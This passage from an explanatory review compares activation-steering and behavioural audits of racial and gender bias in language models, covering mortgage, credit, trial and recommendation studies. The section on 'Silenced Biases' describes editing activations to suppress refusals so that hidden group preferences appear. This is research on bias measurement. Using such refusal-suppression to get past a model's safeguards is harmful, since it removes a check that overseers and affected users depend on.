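where **v** is any steering vector and *r* is the push as a fraction of the activation's length. Every vector then pushes equally hard at the same *r*. The mortgage study reports no control of this kind, either with placebo vectors or with random ones.

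Random vectors are the easier control to produce. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the average effect of five random vectors of the same length from its main results. But a random direction is a weak comparison, because activations have thousands of dimensions and most directions have little effect on the answer. A placebo vector scaled to the length of the racial one would be more informative, since it would point in a direction along which names differ.

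How the placebo pairs are formed also matters. The mortgage paper describes them only as names drawn from the same racial group. If both names come at random from the same list of 15, each name appears about equally often on both sides, so the average difference shrinks towards zero as the number of pairs grows, however much the names differ. Splitting the list into two fixed halves avoids this.

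The placebo result still suggests that the model encodes something that separates the Black and white lists, since the average difference between them was larger than the differences within them. That could be race, but it could also be class, frequency or spelling. A search for individual racial features with sparse autoencoders at four layers found none. The researchers suggest that the information may be spread over many features or that the autoencoders may have been too small. The same result would be expected if the vector mostly encoded something other than race.

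### Why did steering work in only one direction?

Tripathy and Buckmann count the asymmetry among their main findings because nobody could have inferred it from the model's equal outputs. They argue that if the model treated race symmetrically, pushing approved white applicants towards the Black average should reverse about as many decisions as pushing approved Black applicants towards the white average.

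One wouldn't expect this from a simple racial bias. If moving towards the Black average makes denial more likely, moving away from it should make approval more likely. Two of the four tests would then reverse few decisions, because pushing approved Black applicants towards the white average and denied white applicants towards the Black average would only reinforce the original decisions.

Steering changed the decisions for approved white applicants but mostly not for denied Black applicants. This difference could arise because the approvals were closer to the decision threshold than the denials. Suppose the score for "approve" minus the score for "deny" is 1 for a typical approved applicant and −4 for a typical denied one, and that steering shifts it by 2 points in either direction. The approved applicant drops to −1 and is now denied, while the denied applicant rises to −2 and is still denied.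 Steering shifts both scores equally but reverses only the approval. Reporting the change in scores instead of the share of reversals would show whether this happened.

The asymmetry rules out the explanation that any large disturbance makes Gemma answer "deny". If that were true, pushing approved Black applicants the same distance in the opposite direction should also have produced many denials, and it did not. So the direction matters, and in Gemma the direction towards Black names is the unfavourable one. This is the strongest evidence in the study that the vector is related to creditworthiness. However, it comes from 32 applications and one prompt, and the different pattern in Qwen shows that it does not generalise across models.

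Steering might also act on the answer's letter rather than its meaning, since the prompt always used "A" for approve and "B" for deny. The version of Gemma that hadn't yet been trained to follow instructions approved every application, and the researchers suspect this was because "A" is a more common token.

Gao, Peng and colleagues tested for this problem with questions about whether a behaviour was taboo, normal or expected, with the answers labelled A, B and C. They calculated a steering vector, then reassigned the letters without changing the vector. Across four models and all five reassignments, the vector shifted the scores more towards the letter that had originally stood for the target answer than towards the answer itself. On another dataset, about whether actions were good or bad, the shift mostly followed the answer's meaning rather than the original letter.

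Their vectors came from pairs of prompts with different correct answers, so they were likely to contain information about the letters. The mortgage vector is less likely to, because its pairs nearly always got the same answer. Still, even a small component related to the letters could matter after the vector is multiplied by 40. Swapping the letters would be an easy way to check.

### Can move decisions, or does move them?

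Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that changing a model's activations can show that the change affects the output on the prompts tested, but not that the model normally produces its output that way. By that standard, the mortgage experiment shows only that a large enough push along this direction makes Gemma deny mortgages.

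The ordinary audit is the better test of whether the model uses the names, because changing the name moves the activation by the natural amount. Neither the decisions nor the scores changed detectably. If the effect of steering is proportional to its strength, and a push 40 times the natural difference lowers the score for approval by 4 points, the natural difference would lower it by 0.1. That could reverse only the closest decisions and might be too small for the audit to detect.

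Tripathy and Buckmann think it more likely that the signal is strong but the model suppresses it. An auditor could test this by adding **d** to applications with white names at a strength of 1, which would keep activations within their usual range. If that lowered the scores but changing the name did not, something else in the model's ordinary computation would have to be cancelling the effect.

They argue that a suppressed signal is a risk because changed instructions or further training could lead the model to act on it, and they produced racial gaps both ways. This is a good reason to repeat an audit whenever a company changes its prompt or retrains its model, but it is weaker evidence that the original model was biased, because any model that can tell the two lists of names apart could learn to treat them differently, even if it had never linked race to credit before.

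### Does alignment remove a bias or hide it?

To show that training suppressed a bias, researchers need to compare the model before and after training. The mortgage study doesn't allow this comparison, because the earlier version of Gemma approved every applicant. Other studies have compared models before and after alignment, the training developers use to make a model helpful and harmless.

Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, studied occupations and sports instead of names. They gave three models sentences such as "My friend is a nurse" and had each model continue the text 60 times for each occupation. With *F*, *M* and *N* for the numbers of continuations that described a woman, a man or a person of unstated gender, the bias for an occupation is

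(*F* − *M*) / (*F* + *M* + *N*)

They measured the internal association from the same prompts by projecting the last token's activation onto a gender direction built from pairs such as "she" and "he". They compared the spread across occupations along this direction with the spread along 200 random directions, to see how much would arise by chance.

The researchers then trained the models on more than 12,000 examples designed to reduce gender bias. In Llama-3.1-8B, the bias for electricians shrank from −0.90 to −0.17. The internal associations also weakened, but they were still stronger than those along random directions, and the order of occupations from most male to most female stayed much the same. When the researchers added an instruction inviting the model to use stereotypes, the bias in its text returned to about its original level or higher.

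That last result needs careful interpretation, since a model has to know a stereotype to follow such an instruction. A better test is to remove the association and see what changes. Before the extra training, deleting the gender direction at every layer lowered a measure of gender differences between occupations from 0.44 to 0.08. After the training, when the instruction had brought the bias back, deletion lowered it from 0.39 to 0.11. Unlike a push of 40, deletion removes a signal already present in ordinary activations, so it gives better evidence of what the model uses. However, setting the position to zero can itself produce unusual activations, and deleting a random direction would be a useful comparison.

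The training reduced the bias in short texts for English learners from 0.28 to 0.08, but did not reduce it in bedtime stories. The remaining associations therefore still affected what the model wrote, and an auditor could have discovered this by reading the stories.

Earlier studies often found only weak links between a model's internal associations and its outputs. Bouchouchi and colleagues think this was partly because those studies measured the two with different prompts. They found high correlations for occupations and sports, and correlations near zero for subjects unrelated to gender, such as diseases. Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) found a moderate correlation of 0.55 in the chat version of Llama 2 and a weaker match in BERT.

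A model's internal associations can differ from its output even before alignment. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) found that models that describe images could have female associations internally while describing the person as male. This mismatch existed before alignment, and alignment made it stronger.

Refusals can also hide bias. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten open models questions such as which of ten nationalities was most likely to excel as a job candidate. The models often declined to answer. When the researchers altered the models' activations to make refusals rarer, all ten models chose some groups significantly more often than others.

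They tried to rule out the possibility that their intervention had created these preferences. The examples they used to build it did not mention social groups, and the intervention left scores on a standard bias test largely unchanged as long as the models could still decline to answer. But the questions ask a model to choose between groups with no information about any individual, so it has little to base its choice on except stereotypes. A model that picks one nationality under these conditions may still rate two matched applicants equally, and a model that normally refuses to answer isn't favouring anyone.

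### Can a model represent race too little?

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found in *Aligned but Blind* that models that represent race more strongly tend to behave better, roughly the opposite of what we would expect if encoded race were a hidden bias. They compared versions of Llama 3 before and after alignment on two kinds of prompt. In explicit prompts, they asked the model whether it agreed with a stereotype, such as that "black" is related to weapons. In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet".

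In the 70-billion-parameter model, alignment reduced agreement with explicit stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But it increased the share of implicit answers that linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4% (50% would be neutral). When the prompts used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead of "black" and "white", the aligned model gave the stereotyped answer only 38.5% of the time.

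To find out why, the researchers studied the 8-billion-parameter versions. They copied the activation for each word or name into a blank in a new question, which asked whether the blank referred to race or colour. The table shows the resulting increase in the probability of "color" minus the increase in the probability of "race", averaged over layers.

| Activation copied from an implicit prompt | Before alignment | After alignment |
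|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | −0.022 | 0.188 |
| "Black" and "white", stated to be colours | −0.022 | 0.189 |
| Names | −0.038 | −0.345 |

The aligned model treated the ambiguous words "black" and "white" as colours but associated the names with race much more strongly than the earlier version did. Sun and colleagues suggest that recognising race activates the model's safeguards, and that the implicit prompts did not activate them. As evidence, they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" with ones from a phrase explicitly about race, which reduced stereotyped answers from 97.3% to 71.2%. Training the model to read the ambiguous words as racial reduced stereotyped answers to 42.4%.

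If a model reads "black" as a colour, its answers may not be about people at all. Stating that the words were colours gave almost the same rate of supposedly biased answers (93.6%). Sun and colleagues count any association that could plausibly be taken as racial. This is defensible for text that people will read, but it doesn't reliably show how a model would treat an applicant. The internal measure also has a weakness. The question offers only two answers and a name is obviously not a colour, so a model that is better at following instructions would choose "race" for names more often. The aligned model's scores were further from zero in all three rows.

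With names, though, which are what matter in an audit, the version that represented race more clearly was not more biased. A large difference between Black and white names inside a model therefore doesn't measure how unfairly the model treats people. The difference may even help prevent unfair treatment.

### Is it a bias to know what a name suggests?

Interviewers can usually see roughly how old an applicant is, and often guess their race. Few would call this discrimination unless it affected the decision. By the same standard, a model is not biased merely because it encodes that Lakisha is a name common among Black women. It needs such knowledge to discuss the history of names or to help a researcher check a lender's records for discrimination. Tripathy and Buckmann leave open whether developers should try to remove demographic information, since it may have legitimate uses and removing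 it could make the model less capable.

A model that associates a group with poor credit or violence is more troubling than one that only recognises the group. The association is an unfair basis for judging an individual, and the model may act on it in a setting nobody has tested. An auditor who finds such an association has good reason to look for prompts where it affects decisions. But a mean-difference vector alone shows only that the model distinguishes the names. To show that the model also associates one group with being a bad risk, the auditor has to find that moving an activation along the vector by a realistic amount makes denial more likely, and that a placebo vector of the same length does not.

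A model can also treat names equally and still disadvantage a group through another cue. *It's How You Ask* (2026) varied the name at the end of a message and whether the message's style was more typical of women or of men. The writing style affected the replies, but the name's gender had virtually no effect.

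## Does an internal audit find what a behavioural audit misses?

An internal measure adds something if it predicts unequal treatment in new situations better than a good behavioural audit that took the same effort. Finding an internal difference isn't enough to show that an internal audit was worth doing, because two lists of names almost always produce different activations. The behavioural audit used for comparison has to be good because almost any method looks useful compared with a test that uses two names and one prompt.

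Suppose an auditor studies many models and records three numbers for each: the gap on some familiar tasks, *B*, an internal quantity, *I*, and the gap on new tasks, *G*. The auditor can then fit

*G* = *a* + *bB* + *cI* + error

and see whether including *I* makes the predictions more accurate for models left out of the fit. If measuring *I* takes a week, the fair comparison is with a *B* that also got an extra week, perhaps for more names and prompts.

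### Did bias in word embeddings predict bias in applications?

Researchers first asked this question about word embeddings. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested the common assumption that an embedding with a lower score on an association test leads to a fairer application. They made English and Spanish embeddings more or less biased, then used them in systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. For each system, they compared the embedding's score with the difference in the system's performance between groups.

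Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared internal and behavioural measures of bias across hundreds of trained models. The two were moderately correlated in a few conditions, but uncorrelated or negatively correlated in most. The researchers advised developers to test applications directly.

Part of the problem was that the two measures often concerned different stereotypes. One association test measured whether words for men were closer to mathematics and words for women closer to the arts, while the pronoun test was about occupations such as physician and secretary. In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) took the words for the association test from the application's test data. The correlations became moderate to high for the pronoun test but stayed weak or absent for hate speech.

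Matching the measures in this way makes them agree more, but it doesn't help an auditor predict behaviour on an untested task. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) revisited an internal measure that had correlated strongly with behaviour when researchers measured both on the same dataset. On a different dataset, the internal measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in behaviour.

*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) reviews earlier work and reports that results for later language models are also mixed. Most of the studies concern generated text rather than decisions. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metrics for pre-trained models and prompted tasks, and found that biases can carry over from one to the other.

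### How does a sensitivity audit work?

In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) make the most direct case for internal audits. They ran both kinds of audit on the same models in four tasks: criminal trials, credit scoring, university admissions and medical questions. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and three models of similar size adapted for law, finance and medicine.

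They built the steering vectors from text unrelated to most of the tasks. For gender, they used sentences that ChatGPT wrote to reflect gender stereotypes, and for race, text in African American and mainstream American English. They gave more weight to sentences that the model associated strongly with one group, whereas a plain mean difference weights every sentence equally.

They then removed any explicit mention of the attribute from each application and replaced the activation **h** at every token of one layer with

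**h**′ = **h** − ρ**u** + λ**v**

Here **v** is the steering vector, **u** is the unit vector in the same direction, and ρ is how far the activation already lies from a neutral point along that direction. Subtracting ρ**u** moves every application's activation to the neutral point. Adding λ**v** then pushes the activation towards one group or the other. For gender, λ ran from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) in steps of 0.2.

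The *sensitivity slope* is the slope of the straight line that best fits the model's outputs at these eleven values of λ. If the average probability of "bad credit" is 45% at −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the slope is −5 percentage points. The model passes the audit if the slope is closer to zero than a threshold the auditor has chosen.

Cyberey and colleagues scaled **v** so that λ between −1 and 1 covers roughly the range of gender or race signals the model showed on their example sentences. This range is much more realistic than the pushes of 5 to 40 times the natural difference in the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann. But a sentence full of gender stereotypes may carry a far stronger signal than the name on a loan application, and Cyberey and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may not suit the inputs in a real audit.

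### What did steering find in credit decisions?

In admissions and medicine, both kinds of audit mostly found small differences, so steering doesn't produce a large bias in every task. The results were more interesting in the credit task, where the models labelled 1,000 profiles of German bank customers as good or bad credit risks.

In the behavioural audit, each customer's profile first stated their gender, but Cyberey and colleagues later used first names instead. The table compares the results, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean that the model was less likely to call women a bad risk.

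| Model | Stated gender | Most gendered names | Steering slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.69 | −4.26 | −5.11 |
| Ministral-8B | −1.16 | −2.94 | −2.36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.30 | −0.91 | −1.17 |
| Fin-Llama3-8B | +1.10 | −1.84 | −3.66 |

(The paper gives −1.78 in another place for Qwen's result with stated gender.)

An auditor who only stated the customer's gender would have found almost no bias in Llama and got its direction wrong in the finance model. Steering pointed to an advantage for women in both models, and tests with names confirmed it. Across the four models, the steering slopes in the table correlate with the gaps for names at about 0.8, while the gaps for stated gender barely correlate with them. An internal audit should be able to make this kind of prediction, since the gender vector came from sentences unrelated to credit. But with only four models, a correlation of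 0.8 could easily be due to chance.

The same table also weakens the case for steering. Better-chosen names revealed most of Llama's gap without access to the weights, and for Qwen, steering found no more than stating the customer's gender did. Steering and the test with names both needed about 11,000 runs per model, because steering applied eleven values of λ to 1,000 profiles and the name test gave each of the same profiles a name from each of eleven bands, from most masculine to most feminine.

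The name gaps and the steering slope are also in different units. A name gap is the difference between two groups of names, while the slope is the change per unit of λ. Moving λ from −1 to 1 covers two units, so Llama's slope implies a change of about 10 points. To predict how Llama treats Emily and Greg, an auditor would need to know where those names fall on the λ scale.

The gap of −4.26 for names comes from the names at the two extremes of the gender scale. When Cyberey and colleagues also included names from the next band at each end, the gap shrank to −1.26. That is odd if the model is responding to gender, since a name that is 95% female is almost as recognisable as a woman's name as one that is 100% female. Rarity might explain some of the drop. Common names tend to have at least a few registrations for the other sex, so names that only women have are probably less common.

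Cyberey and colleagues also checked whether their gender vector reflects how people use names. They prompted each model with "The gender of [name] is" and measured where the next activation fell along the vector. This position had a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82 with the share of people with that name who are women. The vector therefore captures something about gender, but An and colleagues got similar or stronger correlations by simply asking models.

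### Why did steering contradict stated race?

In the trial task, the only evidence was something the defendant had said, in either African American or mainstream English. The table shows how many percentage points each change towards a Black defendant raised or lowered the conviction rate.

| Model | Dialect | Stated race | Steering, vector from dialect | Steering, vector from texts about racial identity |
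|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.41 | −14.44 | +3.21 | +2.69 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.29 | −7.78 | +6.61 | +6.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.88 | −6.35 | +2.25 | +1.75 |
| Saul-7B (law) | +2.91 | −14.70 | +19.66 | +4.62 |

All four models convicted defendants less often when the prompt described them as Black, but steering the models towards the Black end of the race vector increased convictions. An auditor who trusted the stated labels would conclude that the models favour Black defendants, the opposite of what steering suggests.

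Cyberey and colleagues consider steering more reliable because two vectors from different sources gave effects in the same direction, but both vectors could reflect something other than race. For example, text in dialect and text that people wrote to portray a racial identity might both be unusually informal, and a model might be more likely to convict someone who speaks informally. The size of the effect was less consistent than its direction. For the legal model, one vector gave a slope four times as large as the other's. The study reports no comparison with placebo or random vectors of the same length.

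The two results could both be correct if naming a race activates safeguards that subtler cues do not, as Sun and colleagues suggest for ambiguous words. On that view, steering reveals how a model treats people whose race it has only inferred. But the dialect results don't fit this explanation well. In three of the four models, changing the dialect itself slightly lowered convictions, while steering with a vector built from dialect raised them, so steering got the direction of the dialect's effect wrong.

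### Do strong associations lead to unequal decisions?

An internal audit often finds that a model associates a group with something relevant to the decision, such as wealth or crime. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested whether models with stronger associations also make more biased decisions. It used Chilean surnames, some of which strongly suggest that a person belongs to the elite.

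The study compared ten elite surnames with ten common ones and used ten rare ones as a control. To measure association, it asked eight models to divide 100 points among levels of status, such as how prestigious a university someone with the surname had probably attended. To measure decisions, it gave the models 192 invented profiles for academic selection, hiring, research fellowships and legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and only the name changed. The table shows the results for elite surnames minus those for common ones.

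| Model | Association (points out of 100) | Decision score | Decision score in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.10 | −0.010 | −0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.60 | +0.052 | +0.002 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.75 | −0.068 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.80 | −1.365 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.85 | +0.536 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.00 | −0.026 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.00 | +0.146 | +0.095 |
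| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.00 | −1.266 | −0.034 |

Seven of the eight models clearly associated the elite surnames with higher status. For five of those seven, the study ruled out an effect on decisions of a tenth of a standard deviation or more. An auditor who treated the association as evidence of discrimination would have been wrong about at least those five.

Across the eight models, the correlation between association and the effect on decisions was 0.20. With so few models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79, so the true relationship could still be strong. An auditor would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and nearly 200 to detect one of 0.2. Across 80 combinations of model and surname pair, the correlation was only 0.07, but combinations from the same model are not independent.

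The models also showed little unequal treatment to predict. They mostly followed the evidence in the profiles, and Gemini's scores ranked applicants almost exactly as the study's formula did. When the instructions left out the weights for each kind of evidence, elite surnames still had no clear advantage after correction for multiple tests. Spending had passed a preset limit by 35 cents, so the study omitted some planned robustness checks, including repeated runs and English prompts.

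The study elicited the associations with prompts rather than reading them from activations, so it shows only that a strong association in a model's answers need not affect its decisions. An association in its activations might predict decisions better or worse than one in its answers.

Associations seem to matter more when a prompt contains little other relevant information. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 pair names or group labels with words, then make a related choice, such as whether Julia or Ben should lead a workshop on weddings and which of them should lead one on management. For each one-point increase in the bias score from the word pairs, which runs from −1 to 1, the odds of a stereotyped choice were about 2.7 times higher. However, both tasks were in the same prompt, so the word pairs could have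 influenced the later choice.

Bai and colleagues also found that this test predicted GPT-4's choices better than embeddings did. The embeddings came from a separate OpenAI model, so the result is only weak evidence about whether GPT-4's own activations would have done better.

### Does a larger internal difference mean a larger change in behaviour?

Yan and colleagues tested this in a study of film recommendations, using conversations that hinted at the user's race, gender or age. For each of nine kinds of cue, they ran 50 pairs of conversations, one with the cue and one without, through five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They then compared the relative length of the activation difference in each pair with the change in recommendations.

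For cues that suggested a Black user, the length of the internal difference correlated at 0.72 to 0.85 with the increase in recommendations of films associated with Black culture. The highest correlation for any cue was 0.87. For cues that suggested a white user, the recommendations didn't reliably change in any model, and the correlations were weak.

These results show that activations and behaviour can be closely linked, but not that activations predict anything new. An auditor has to run the model on both conversations to calculate the internal difference, and could then just compare the recommendations. Some correlation is also expected, because Yan and colleagues measured the activation where the answer begins, and chose the layers where replacing it changed the next word most in the same conversations. The length of the difference also doesn't show which group benefits.

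A cue's topic could also affect the model's answer. A conversation about Kwanzaa could lead to films about Black culture even if the model never infers anything about the user's race. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate the effect of topic from the effect of inferred race.

They also tested book and article recommendations in Llama-3-8B, choosing the layers again for each. The correlation for cues to a Black user remained fairly strong, at 0.67 for books and 0.78 for articles. For cues to a female user, it fell from 0.66 for films to 0.17 for books and −0.10 for articles, so an internal measure that works for one kind of request can fail on another.

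The internal and behavioural results also differed when a conversation suggested both a race and a gender. The internal difference was close to the sum of the differences for each cue alone. But across the models and pairs of attributes tested, recommendations changed by 28% to 38% less than the sum of the changes each cue caused alone. An auditor who wants to know how a model treats Black women therefore still has to test the model's recommendations with their names, and can't rely on adding the internal effects of race and gender.

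### What does a weak probe result mean?

Internal audits can also miss things. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied how a probe's performance depends on the texts it classifies. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a random text from one group than to a random text from the other. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

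Suppose that a share α of the texts contain an obvious sign of the group and the rest contain none. The probe will rank a pair correctly if at least one text has the sign. If neither does, which happens with probability (1 − α)², it will be right half the time. The best possible AUC is therefore

AUC = 1 − (1 − α)²/2

This gives 1 when every text has a sign, 0.755 when 30% do, and 0.549 when 5% do, even though the model is the same. The full formula, which allows for weaker signs, predicted results for six models and four kinds of bias with a typical error of 0.015.

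In audits that use names such as Lakisha and Emily, nearly every text contains a signal of the applicant's race, so a near-perfect probe is unsurprising. Most real Black applicants don't have a distinctively Black name, and a probe might do much worse on their applications. Hai and Li estimate that an auditor with 300 texts can't reliably detect a signal that appears in fewer than about 5% of them. They recommend describing a failure to detect such a signal as "underpowered", not as evidence that the model is unbiased. They also say that the link between what probes detect and biased behaviour is still an open question.

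### How should an auditor combine the two results?

An auditor who runs both audits can get four combinations of results. In the table, a signal "affects scores" if changing it by a realistic amount changes them more than a placebo vector of the same length does.

| Do names change decisions? | Does the internal signal affect scores? | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model treats the names unequally, and the signal may be part of the cause. Removing it is worth trying, after checking whether it represents race or something else, such as class or rarity. |
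| Yes | No | The model treats the names unequally. The cause may be in another signal, layer or token, and the internal result is no defence. |
| No | Yes | The model could act on the signal in other circumstances. The auditor should try other prompts and cues before calling the model discriminatory. |
| No | No | There is no sign of bias for these names and prompts, provided both tests could have detected a gap large enough to matter. |

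An internal audit's result is never a reason to dismiss a gap in a model's decisions. Applicants with the disadvantaged names lose out whether or not anyone can find the cause, and a model can disadvantage people through a cue it doesn't associate with race, as OLMo2-7B did with dialect.

Internal audits are most promising when changing names doesn't change decisions but the internal signal still affects scores. Llama roughly fit this pattern in the credit task. Stating the customer's gender made little difference, but steering made more, and a further test with names then found a gap. In the mortgage study, Tripathy and Buckmann didn't show that steering by a realistic amount affects the scores, so it's unclear whether their result fits the pattern.

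### What else could an internal audit offer?

An internal audit could help an auditor decide where to look, even if it often raises false alarms. Suppose a model has 100 possible uses, 10 of which involve a serious gap, and the auditor has time to test only 10 thoroughly. Testing 10 uses at random would find one serious gap on average. If an internal measure flags 20 uses, including 8 of the 10 serious ones, testing 10 of the flagged uses at random would find four on average. But a quick behavioural test of all 100 uses might do just as well, so a fair comparison should include one.

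Internal access can also help find a cause, for example by removing the directions for race and class one at a time to see which one the model uses. Varying class in the application itself would give some of the same information without access to the weights.

Another use is to check the side effects of a repair such as affine editing, which might remove information about qualifications along with race. Cyberey and colleagues used a measure that would help here, the first-order Sobol' index. For an input *x*, such as credit history, it is

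*S* = Var(average output for each value of *x*) / Var(output)

which is the share of the variation in the model's answers that *x* explains on its own. In Llama's credit decisions, credit history had an index of 0.33 without any gender cue and 0.34 with steering. Across the four credit models, steering changed the indices of the five most important variables by no more than 0.01, while adding names changed them by up to 0.07. So steering barely affected how much the models relied on the financial information. This doesn't prove that the vector contains only gender, since it could also contain something that isn't among those variables.

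Repairing bias for one attribute can also affect another. When Yan and colleagues removed the gender direction from Mistral-7B in conversations that hinted at both race and gender, the share of films associated with a gender fell by 17 percentage points, and the share associated with a race hardly changed. But in Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction in conversations that hinted at race and age reduced race-related recommendations by 13 points and age-related ones by 10. An auditor who checked only race would have missed the change in age-related recommendations.

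Internal tests may also be harder to game. Cyberey and colleagues point out that developers can train a model to pass the tests they expect without fixing the underlying problem. A developer who knows which names an auditor uses could train the model to treat those names equally. But a developer who knew the auditor's steering vector could train against that too, so keeping part of the test secret would help with both kinds of audit.

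### What does it cost?

The biggest drawback of an internal audit is that it requires the model's weights or a developer willing to run the tests, whereas anyone who can send prompts to a model can run a behavioural audit. Employers often use proprietary models whose weights they never see. Cyberey and colleagues cite an argument by Casper and others that auditors need access to weights and activations, but most outside auditors of proprietary models don't have it.

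Internal audits also involve more choices that can change the result. In tests on two older models, Hai and Li found that using the best layer instead of the last raised a probe's AUC by 0.009 to 0.06 when only some of the texts mentioned a group. The best layer differed between models and kinds of bias. Replacing template sentences with more natural ones roughly halved the measured separation between groups.

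Because the auditor can choose the layer, token and vector, false positives are likely unless the auditor makes those choices on one set of names and prompts and reports the result on another. Behavioural auditors can also try many prompts and report the worst, but others can more easily judge whether a prompt is realistic than whether layer 24 was a sensible choice.

Most of the experiments that edit activations used open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Many of the models that companies use are much larger, so the results may not apply to them.

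### Do audit rules ask for internal evidence?

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to obtain an independent bias audit before using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion. The city's rules ask for selection rates, or rates of scoring above the median, by sex, by race or ethnicity and by combinations of the two. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool selects 20% of Black applicants and 25% of white applicants, and no group has a higher rate than 25%, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.8. These calculations use only the tool's outputs, and the law doesn't require auditors to test the tool by swapping names.

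The European Union's AI Act classes many systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its rules for these systems, which the European Commission proposed in 2025 to postpone, cover more than outputs. Developers have to check their data for possible biases and document how the system works, and authorities can demand the source code if documents and tests are not enough to judge whether the system complies. But the Act doesn't require anyone to probe or steer a model's activations.
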